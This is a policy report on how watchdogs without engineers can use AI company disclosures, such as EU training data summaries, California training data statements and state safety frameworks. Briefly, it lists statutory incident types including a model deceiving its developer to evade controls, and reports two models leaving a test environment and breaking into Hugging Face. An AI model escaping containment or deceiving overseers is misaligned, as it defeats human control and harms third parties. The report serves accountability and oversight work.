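# Which AI company disclosures can watchdogs without technical staff use?

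## Who the watchdogs are, what AI companies must publish, and what counts as use

AI company disclosures are documents that AI developers publish or file with an authority about how they build, test and run their models. Until recently the companies chose what to put in them. In May 2024 twenty leading firms signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a voluntary promise to publish a safety framework, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for the most advanced models by the Washington think tank CSIS. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has also imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Two Californian laws took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois follow in 2027. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California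 Legislature found that voluntary reporting was not always "consistent and sufficient", and that both the government and the public needed better information.

Few members of the public are likely to read such a document. The more likely readers are watchdogs, which are groups outside government and industry that check companies' conduct in the public interest. Many watchdogs have no engineers or machine learning researchers on staff.

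### The groups and what they can do

Consumer organisations want to know whether a product does what its maker promises. Creators' societies ask whose books, songs and pictures went into the training data, while trade unions ask who labelled that data and whose work the system may replace. Digital rights groups look at privacy, discrimination and free expression. Corporate accountability groups hold companies to their own promises, whatever the subject. The Midas Project, for example, grades companies on how well they have kept the Seoul commitments.

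EU law serves some of these interests better than others. In its published answers on training data summaries, the European Commission links the summaries to rights in copyright, data protection, consumer protection, non-discrimination and freedom of science, but not to labour rights. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute welcomed new detail on data labelling in the EU's code for model makers, but proposed adding the names of the organisations that curate and label datasets. A union would need those names to know which employer to ask.

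A group without engineers can find a document, save a dated copy, read it and compare it with another. It can also write to the company, brief a journalist or a legislator, and file a complaint. SB 53 requires each report on a new model to include a way for individuals to contact the developer. It also lets members of the public report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. In Brussels, the Commission has opened a complaint tool that any person or organisation can use, Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The tool covers suspected breaches that only the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can handle. Watchdogs already have some standing in Brussels. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that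 the Act's Advisory Forum had elected a deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, as one of its two chairs.

Even with all of this, a lay group cannot examine the model itself, rerun the company's tests or search the training data, so it depends on what the company has written down.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Training data summaries describe what a company trained its model on. In the EU, the public summary follows a fixed template with three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and a description of how the company processed the data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) leaves the format open. The law, now *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers to post a statement on their websites covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information,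 and when the developer collected them. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) cites a legislative analysis that lists letting consumers compare competing systems as one of the law's aims. A lay reader can make that comparison by reading two summaries, without any technical testing.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which dangers it tests for, what results would count as serious, and what it will then do. The central element is the threshold, which is the test result or level of ability at which the framework calls for further safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to cover ten topics in their frameworks, including thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the company's own internal use of them. Developers must also follow what they have written, so outsiders can judge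 their later conduct against it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, covers the same ten topics but requires a description "in detail", which the Californian text does not. The American frameworks only have to address catastrophic risk, which all three states define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A group that works on discrimination or consumer fraud may therefore find nothing on its subject. The EU's code covers a wider set of risks, including large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights.

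Test results usually appear in a system card, the report that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A shorter version is often called a model card. The tests are called evaluations, which are structured trials of what a model can do or how it behaves. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may do so in a system card. Test results are the most technical of the four kinds of disclosure, but a reader who cannot judge a score can still check whether the card gives a result for each danger in the company's framework and whether an outside evaluator took part.

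Incident accounts describe something that went wrong. They come in two forms that are easy to confuse, because companies publish some accounts by choice and must file others in confidence. The duty to file in California covers only a critical safety incident, which SB 53 limits to these events:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury;
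- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

That list leaves out much of what the public would call an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. A watchdog who read that post would have known about as much as the regulator did.

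### What reaches the public and what does not

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. This report's account of the code draws on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which paraphrases each measure, and the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The fullest text for Illinois is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final enrolment. The code, the Illinois act and the other statutes divide the material between the public and officials as follows.

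| Regime | Public | Only to an authority | Dates | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Training data summary on a fixed template | Nothing under this provision | New models since 2 August 2025; older ones by 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports; technical documentation on request (companies building on the model also receive part of it) | Published 10 July 2025 | artificialintelligenceact.eu; European Union |
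| California AB 2013 | Training data statement on twelve topics | Nothing | Since 1 January 2026 | California Civil Code |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, and changes to it with reasons; report with each new model | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | Since 1 January 2026; first anonymised incident report due from 1 January 2027 | California Legislature |
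| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53, plus a list of large developers that have registered | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use | From 1 January 2027; anonymised report from 1 January 2028 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | As New York, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028; anonymised report by 1 January 2029 | Illinois General Assembly |

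Article 53(1)(d) and AB 2013 make public everything they require companies to write about training data. The three state safety laws do the same for safety frameworks and reports on new models, apart from redactions. But all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a watchdog cannot get them through a public records request. It will instead get an anonymized, aggregated annual report, and the statutes direct even that to legislators and the governor. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) expects Cal OES to publish California's report.

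Under the EU Code, officials receive the most useful material, and the public sees little of it. A full model report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that someone other than the company can interpret the results. Lay readers could probably use these samples more easily than almost anything else in a test report, because they show what the model was asked and how it answered. The AI Office receives them, while the public gets at most a high-level summary. Officials can also request the Code's technical documentation, which covers a model's design, training method, data and energy use, but the Code only encourages companies to consider publishing it. Watchdogs have no equivalent to the AI Office's right to request information. The Office sent model makers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways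 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Coverage also varies by company. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The American safety laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while AB 2013 has no such minimums.

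The dates have changed often, so they need checking. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the AI Act but kept the original timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, as the National Law Review confirmed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York's amendments are law, so older descriptions of that Act can mislead. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the registration and whistleblower duties to 2027 and the framework and audit duties to 2028. The start date for incident reports and reports on new models is less clear. The legislative text gives them no separate later date, which points to January 2027, but one passage in the law firm's summary groups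 them with the 2028 duties.

Two provisions are not prominent in the statutes but matter to groups without engineers. First, all three states let companies redact trade secrets and security details, but a company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, to the extent those concerns allow. Readers can then see where the gaps are and question the reasons for them. Second, from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor the unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied. A lay group cannot make that judgement itself, but it can understand the auditor's if the report is written in plain language. According to CSIS, earlier drafts of the California and New York laws also included mandatory outside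 checks, but legislators removed them.

### Five steps from publication to use

Publishing a document does not mean that anyone has used it, and a download count would not settle the matter either. Use, in the sense that matters for accountability, is a chain of five steps:

1. Someone outside the company finds the document. SB 53 requires companies to publish "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, and the Commission wants the training data summary to accompany the model wherever the provider distributes it.
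2. The reader understands the relevant part well enough to restate it correctly. Understanding the whole is not necessary.
3. The reader compares it with something else, such as an earlier version, a rival's document, the list of topics in the law, or a public event.
4. The comparison yields a specific public claim, which other people can check and the company can dispute.
5. A response follows. The company may correct the document, explain itself or deny the claim, or an official may open an inquiry.

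Suppose a translators' association finds the public summary for a new model. The summary lists a publisher's website among the most heavily scraped domains and gives the collection period as January to June. The publisher had posted a notice barring such collection the previous autumn. The association publishes the two dates side by side and asks the company to explain. None of these steps requires technical staff. If the company answers that it took the pages under a licence, the chain is complete, even though the association was wrong about the breach.

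The third and fourth steps depend heavily on how the company wrote the document. A checkable claim is a statement specific enough that an outsider can compare it with another document or a public event and tell whether the company kept it. For example, an outsider can check "We will publish test results before release" but not "We take a rigorous approach to testing."

The fifth step is the hardest to establish. A company that amends a document a week after a complaint may have planned the change for months, and companies seldom credit their critics. A stated reason, or an official letter that cites the complaint, is much better evidence than timing. A flat denial also counts as a response and completes the chain, though it may change nothing.

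### Limits of the evidence

Most of the evidence on how watchdogs fare at these steps comes from individual cases, not controlled studies. A controlled study would ask readers with and without technical training the same questions about the same document and count the right answers. A case shows only that somebody managed it once. Published cases also probably make the documents seem more usable than they are, because a group that finds something is more likely to report it than a group that gives up partway through a system card.

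Many of the best-documented users are also not lay readers. They are academics or policy specialists, including the staff of organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, which rate companies' safety practices. Leaving them out would discard most of the record, but counting them as ordinary readers would overstate how easy the documents are to use. It is better to judge each case by the skill the act required, whoever performed it. A professor who notices that a company published its test results three weeks after releasing the model has compared two dates, which a consumer group could also have done. If a trade union hires a laboratory to repeat a test, the act still requires engineering skill. Some acts fall in between, such as knowing which of a framework's forty promises to check. This takes no engineering, but it does take familiarity that a specialist has built up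 over years and a newcomer may need weeks to acquire.

Much of the law is also new. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for four, while the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Officials may still respond to complaints they have not yet answered, so the lack of a response at the fifth step is weaker evidence of failure than a document that nobody could find or understand.

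## Training data summaries under the EU template

The EU requires a public summary of training data for every general-purpose AI model on the European market, including free and open-source ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the roughly six-page form that companies must use and the reasoning behind it. The summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights while companies keep their trade secrets.

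For models released since 2 August 2025, the company must publish the summary by the time it releases the model. For older models, the deadline is 2 August 2027, and the company may omit information it cannot recover if it states and justifies the gaps. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, so companies that ignored it during the first year faced no penalty from the Office in that time.

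### What companies must fill in

The first page of the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has fields for the summary's version and date, the company's name and contact details, the models covered, and the date each model went on the EU market. A news publisher can use it to find out whom to write to and to compare the date of the first version with the model's release date. If the summary came weeks later, the company was late.

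The company must also state whether it built the model by modifying an older one. This statement is easy to overlook, but it matters because the summary of a modified model only has to cover the additional data. A publisher whose articles were used to train the original model would not find them in the later summary and would have to follow the link to the earlier one.

The summary next lists the types of content and their amounts. The amounts are of little use because the ranges are so wide. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the middle of the three ranges runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, a factor of ten thousand. The descriptions of content are more useful. The Commission's examples include "press publications" and "visual art works", so a publisher or an artists' group can look for its category, though it will not learn whose articles or pictures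 the company used. The company also gives the latest month in which it collected data. A publisher that began blocking AI companies after that month knows that the block came too late for this model.

Public datasets are collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download for free. The company must name and link to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type it used. An artists' group can look up a named image collection and search it for members' work, perhaps with some technical help. But the 3% rule can leave sizable collections unnamed. If a company trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. A pirated library of 200,000 books, at 100,000 tokens a book, would come to 20 billion.

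The template covers licensed data most briefly. The company ticks yes or no for whether it has concluded licensing agreements with rights holders, and ticks the types of content. The Commission reasons that the rights holders who signed the agreements already know about them, but a publisher can't learn from the form whether its competitors have been paid. A watchdog could still check a "no" against press releases about licensing deals. For private data from other sources, such as database vendors, the company has to name the main datasets only if their use is publicly known, and can otherwise describe them in general terms. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials tell rights holders to expect "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", which is more than the form requires.

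In the user data section, the company states whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and describes those products. An artists' group whose members post their work on a platform owned by an AI developer can see whether the developer used data from that platform. For synthetic data, which is material generated by another AI model, the company must name that model if it is on the market and link to its summary. A publisher could then trace its articles one step back, to the training data of the model that generated the material. The last category covers all other data, including scanned books, offline archives and data that people labelled for the company. It is relevant to newspapers with print archives and to trade unions, although the company need not say who did the labelling.

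The final part covers how the company processed the data. EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, which includes AI training, unless the rights holder has opted out. The company must describe which opt-out methods it respected. The best known is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. If a company mentions only robots.txt, an artists' group that reserved its members' rights in its terms of use can ask whether the company respected that opt-out. The company must also describe how it removed illegal content, which the Commission says includes the unauthorised use of copyrighted works. The description can be general, and *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the European digital policy group Open Future, warns that a company could write "We implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering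 mechanisms" and technically comply.

The template does not require companies to explain how they chose data to make a model more capable, or to give the proportions in which they mixed their sources. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that lists of contents will not produce accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. This objection matters most to researchers who study bias. A good list of contents would be enough for a publisher who wants to know whether a company took its articles.

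### The list of crawled websites

The part of the form on crawled websites is the important one for most rights holders. It covers pages the company collected with a crawler, a program that visits websites and copies what it finds. The company must name its crawlers, say what they were for and how they behaved at paywalls and password pages, and give the first and last month of collection. A publisher that knows a crawler's name can search its server records for past visits and block future ones.

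The company must then list the domains (addresses such as example.com) that rank in the top 10% by the amount of content it scraped. A small or medium-sized company need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For example, a company that scraped two million domains would have to list 200,000 of them, or 1,000 if it were small or medium-sized.

A publisher that finds its domain on the list knows that the company scraped the site and trained on some of what it took, but not which articles it used. A publisher that doesn't find its domain can conclude much less, because the site may fall in the other 90% or its pages may have reached the company by another route. For example, the non-profit Common Crawl publishes very large free copies of the web, which companies report under public datasets rather than in the domain list.

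The wording causes a further problem for artists. Open Future (2024), working with Mozilla, had proposed a separate list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of content. The Commission instead wrote that the 10% should be "representative" across types "where applicable", which companies can read as permission to make one combined list. If a company scraped 900 text sites and 100 picture sites, separate lists would name 90 text sites and 10 picture sites. A combined list would also have 100 names, but if the text sites were larger by whatever measure the company picked, all 100 could be text sites, and an illustrators' association would find no picture sites on it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was also unclear how companies should measure the size of the content.

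If the list is incomplete, rights holders can ask a company whether it scraped and trained on protected works from a particular domain. The Commission recommends that companies answer, but they are free to refuse. This may still be the most practical part of the scheme for a small publisher, since the request only needs to name one domain and the answer is yes or no.

### How researchers in Dublin grade the summaries

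*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the most thorough review of these documents. It breaks the EU template down into 242 questions. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz leads AI policy at Mozilla, which paid for the work.

An evaluator gives each question a score of 1 if the company's answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable. The evaluator then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. Each question counts towards one of two grades. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether the people it is meant for can access it and understand it well enough to act. The calculation leaves out questions that do not apply, such as details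 of crawlers for a company that used none.

Here is an invented example with five questions about crawled websites:

| Question | Counts towards | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company state whether it used crawlers? | Transparency | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Does it name all its crawlers? | Transparency | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Does it give the collection period? | Transparency | 1 | 5 | 5 |
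| Could a website owner recognise the crawlers by these names? | Usefulness | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Could a website owner tell whether its site is on the domain list? | Usefulness | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The company earns 17.5 of 25 possible points for transparency (70%) and 5 of 20 for usefulness (25%). In the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, weights run from 1 to 25, and an A+ starts at 95%, a C+ at 60%, a C at 50%, a D+ at 40% and a D at 25%. The company would therefore get a C+ for transparency and a D for usefulness.

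The evaluator repeats this for eight parts (seven from the form, plus one for the document as a whole) and combines the results into the two overall grades. The paper describes this last step as averaging the scores of the parts, but the methodology page describes it as dividing all the points earned by all the points available. The difference probably explains why the overall percentages in the preprint are not plain averages of the figures for each part, and it is a reason to quote the letter grades rather than the exact percentages.

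Most of the 242 questions need no technical training. A typical one is "Is the provider name given?" The lab has published the list, and a consumer group could apply a good part of it in a week. The grades have weaknesses, several of which the researchers point out. The researchers set the weights by judgement. They count optional fields as mandatory, so a company can lose marks for omitting something the law does not require. One person scored each of the first summaries and a second checked the scores, which is weaker than two people scoring separately. The researchers assume that a company's statements are true unless something in the summary contradicts them. They had not consulted any rights holders, so a usefulness grade is an informed guess at what a publisher or artist could do with the document.

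The weight for "Document must be easy to find" looks too low for a watchdog without technical staff. It is 1, the lowest possible, yet the lab says finding the summaries was the largest challenge of the project.

### What the researchers found during 2026

In January 2026 the researchers searched the web, model pages, legal pages and technical reports, and found five documents. Four were labelled as public summaries and covered SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, Bielik from the Polish project SpeakLeash, and an image model from Bria AI. Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The fifth was a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the form but wasn't presented as one. Where the form asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4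 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. The researchers found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

That changed as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is labelled "v1" and dated 30 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported average grades of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one and had none. The missing models made up roughly a third of the total on both occasions, even though companies had published many more summaries by December. Chinese developers caught up somewhat. In August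 the lab had found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, and by December it had graded others from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* covers the 64 summaries graded so far. Seven earned an A+ for usefulness, all from four small developers (Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI), while the best-known companies did much worse.

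| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

Small developers can evidently fill in the form well. In its summary for Apertus v1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens and added the exact figure, 17 trillion. It also said that it had filtered the data to respect robots.txt. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) conclude in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can manage this, well-funded laboratories can too.

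The comparison is fair on cost, but it makes the small developers look a little better than it should. The usefulness questions about crawled websites did not apply to Apertus or SmolLM3, and a developer that downloads well-known public datasets only has to name them. SpeakLeash, which did have crawled data to report for Bielik, scored 100% for the usefulness of its section on public datasets but about 51% for the one on crawling. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about that. So part of the gap comes from how the large companies gather data, and the rest from what they chose to leave out.

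### Why the usefulness grades are low

Most companies state that they used Common Crawl, but most do not give the version, as the lab noted in August. Common Crawl releases a new copy of the web at intervals, and each copy contains different pages, so a publisher needs to know the version to look for its own articles in the copy the company used.

The form explicitly requires companies to list the domains they crawled, but the lab found in August that none had done so. The lab's example was Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summary had no information about domains, so readers could not use it to check whether Reddit was among the sources. Some companies, including Mistral, also failed to name their crawlers. Website owners need those names to recognise or block the crawlers.

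Some companies also write one summary for several models. The Commission permits this only if the content would be identical for each model and the company lists them all. The lab criticised Google for publishing single documents for broad families of models that it trained in considerably different ways. An artists' group that objects to one image model in such a family cannot tell which of the listed data Google used to train it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", including models that did not exist when OpenAI wrote it. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models within a family, and the lab found real differences between them.

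A reader with no training can also spot vague wording and omissions by comparing a company's summary with the Commission's form. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, without saying when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering out illegal content. A rights holder cannot hold Microsoft to that, because the statement would be true whether or not the company had used the method. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse, although the Commission names such material on the form.

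A watchdog first has to find the summary. Companies must publish it on their official websites "in a clearly visible and accessible manner". The AI Accountability Lab found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident. Watchdogs can now start from the lab's *Discovered Public Summaries*, which links to each document and an archived copy. The researchers have proposed that the AI Office host all the summaries on one site.

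### Who has used the summaries, and what followed

The first uses of the template were complaints that companies had not published summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) compared the template with what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published with their latest models. Each had published a short passage. OpenAI's, for GPT-5, was one sentence that mentioned public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and trainers. Open Future knows the subject far better than most watchdogs do, but checking OpenAI's disclosure only meant comparing one sentence with a six-page form.

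Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, asked the companies about the summaries in January 2026. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI replied that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. In the same month, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described the Commission as questioning whether the leading firms were complying. Euractiv covered the issue again in March, when the researchers had trouble finding summaries, and in August, when it reported on the poor quality of those they had found.

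Later that month, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. Companies must answer such requests or risk fines. According to the lab's website, the AI Office was still investigating the summaries in December.

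It is unclear whether the watchdogs brought this about. The lab had been sending its findings to the AI Office, and a list of models without summaries would be an obvious starting point for an investigator. But no official has credited the lab, Open Future or Euractiv, and the Office had been in touch with companies before it could compel them to answer. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, calls that earlier period very cooperative. The dates on OpenAI's documents also fit the enforcement deadline much better than they fit any article. The watchdogs' clearest achievement is a record of which companies had published what, and when.

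The circle of watchdogs is also small. Open Future and Mozilla designed the alternative form together. Mozilla then funded and co-wrote the grading study, which credits one of Open Future's authors for support. Euractiv relied on the same researchers. Maynard, an individual, built a separate collection of summaries for comparison in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, and learned more about the state of the regulation than about the models.

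The researchers wrote to the four developers who had published labelled summaries by January, and only the Apertus team replied. It accepted the faults they had found and promised to take them into account next time. The summary for Apertus v1.5 then received a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

The 2027 deadline for older models may partly explain the missing summaries. Open Future warned early on that companies might present new versions as updates of old models to use that deadline. But the lab left models with the 2027 deadline out of its August count, so they cannot explain the 20 summaries it thought were missing then. The later deadline also cannot explain the missing summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3, which were all released after the duty began. The year without enforcement is a better explanation for those. Open Future suggested that each company was waiting for another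 to go first. It also suspected that the companies did not want to show that they all train on much the same material, namely everything publicly available. This is conjecture, but if true, it would weaken any argument that the lists are trade secrets.

Other gaps depend on how one reads the rules about related models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab counts Sol as missing but acknowledges that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary if it built Sol on Luna. Google has 14 of the 46 models on the December list, and some of those may belong to families that Google believes it has already covered. Even Bria AI, which has two A+ grades for usefulness, is on the list for a newer model. Before accusing a company of failing to publish, a watchdog should therefore ask which existing summary, if any, the company thinks applies.

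No rights holder is known to have used a summary to sue, negotiate a licence or obtain a correction. There is also no published account of anyone using the voluntary request route for a single domain. The AI Office will be of limited help because it checks whether a company has filled in the form correctly, not whether the company used a particular work. A newspaper can complain to the Office that the domain list is missing, but it would have to ask the company or go to court to find out whether its articles were in the training data.

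## Training data statements under California's law

California's AB 2013 requires much of the same information as the EU's public summary, but it doesn't give companies a form to fill in. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a training data statement before offering Californians a new generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) or a substantial modification of an old one. The requirement also covers systems released since January 2022.

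Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, lists the twelve topics. Six are yes-or-no questions. The developer must state whether its datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether they include personal information, whether they include aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers with the individuals' identities removed), whether it bought or licensed the datasets, whether it cleaned or processed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The other six topics are the datasets' sources or owners, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points, their types, the period of collection and the dates of first use.

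Companies lay out their answers differently. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings, while QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data* is a set of questions and answers. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI, including advertising, Search, YouTube and the Gemini chatbot. A consumer group comparing products has to find the matching passages itself, and some may not exist.

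### How the legislature weakened the wording

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill from its introduction in January 2024. An Assembly committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data AI products were trained on. When the bill was in the Senate, the California Labor Federation joined its supporters because it feared that employers would use AI to judge workers and job applicants.

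Opponents doubted that the bill was technically feasible, called its terms vague and warned that it would expose trade secrets. Committee amendments then reduced the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". The Senate let companies give the number of data points in general ranges and narrowed the bill to generative AI. The narrower scope may have denied the Labor Federation much of what it wanted, since software that only scores job applicants isn't generative AI. Opponents had also objected to the words "but not limited to", yet those words are still in the California Civil Code.

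Goodwin's lawyers think OpenAI and Anthropic applied the phrase "high-level summary" to each of the twelve topics separately. Neither company named any datasets. The amendment probably made it easier to leave names out, although "a description" would not have guaranteed them either. The "high-level" wording is a weaker excuse for vague answers to the yes-or-no questions, because a simple "yes" or "no" is already high-level.

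### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long. Anthropic's statement is longer and follows the law's list of topics. Goodwin quotes parts of it, as does Johnston, of the watchdog the Midas Project, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Shen and colleagues quote Google's statement.

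| Company | Copyrighted material | Personal information | Dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "data that may be protected by copyright" | "some of our data may include personal information" | "trillions of tokens" |
| Google | "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" | Some datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information" | No figure in the passages that Shen and colleagues quote |
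| Anthropic | "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" | "incidentally" present in data from the internet | "billions of tokens" |

The copyright answers are no use to an author because all three companies wrote "may", which would be true whether they had copied many novels or none.

On personal information, Google came closest to a plain yes, but its "and/or" leaves open which of the two kinds of information it has. Anthropic says more clearly in a separate privacy document, its *Model training notice*, that some of the material "will incidentally contain personal information". Only OpenAI gives lay readers an answer they can act on, by pointing users to a portal where they can stop the company from training on their content. They can also ask OpenAI to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, though that is not the same as removing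 it from the training data.

Comparing the two companies' answers on size could mislead a reader, because OpenAI's "trillions" and Anthropic's "billions" suggest that OpenAI used roughly a thousand times as much data. But in its EU form for Claude Opus 5, *Training Data Summary* (2026), Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which is ten thousand billion. Opus 5 is newer than the models the Californian statement first covered, and "billions" is literally true of any number that large. However, Johnston had already estimated that the Californian figure was too low by a factor of at least ten thousand, partly because Meta had trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion tokens. Anyone with both of Anthropic's documents can now see the mismatch without knowing what a token is.

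OpenAI also said that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. The second date may refer only to the data behind systems released since 2022, which are the only ones the law covers. That would explain why it is later than the release of GPT-3 in 2020. The collection date doesn't help an author tell whether OpenAI collected their book, because a company can collect a 1990 novel in 2019, and OpenAI says it is still collecting.

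OpenAI does not appear to have revised its statement. Copies of the page from 3 June and 16 August 2026 have identical wording, although the date on its "Updated" label changed from about 21 May to about 30 July. The page still contains the sentences that Shen and colleagues quoted in January, even though OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI could argue that such general sentences remain true of each new model. A watchdog would need its own dated copies to see that the wording had not changed, because the new date suggests a revision. No revised version of Google's or Anthropic's statement has been found.

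### Why a description cannot tell an author whether a company used their book

Shen and colleagues argue that lawmakers should first decide what a disclosure is for, because the purpose determines how much a company has to reveal. They distinguish several levels of disclosure, which come down to four:

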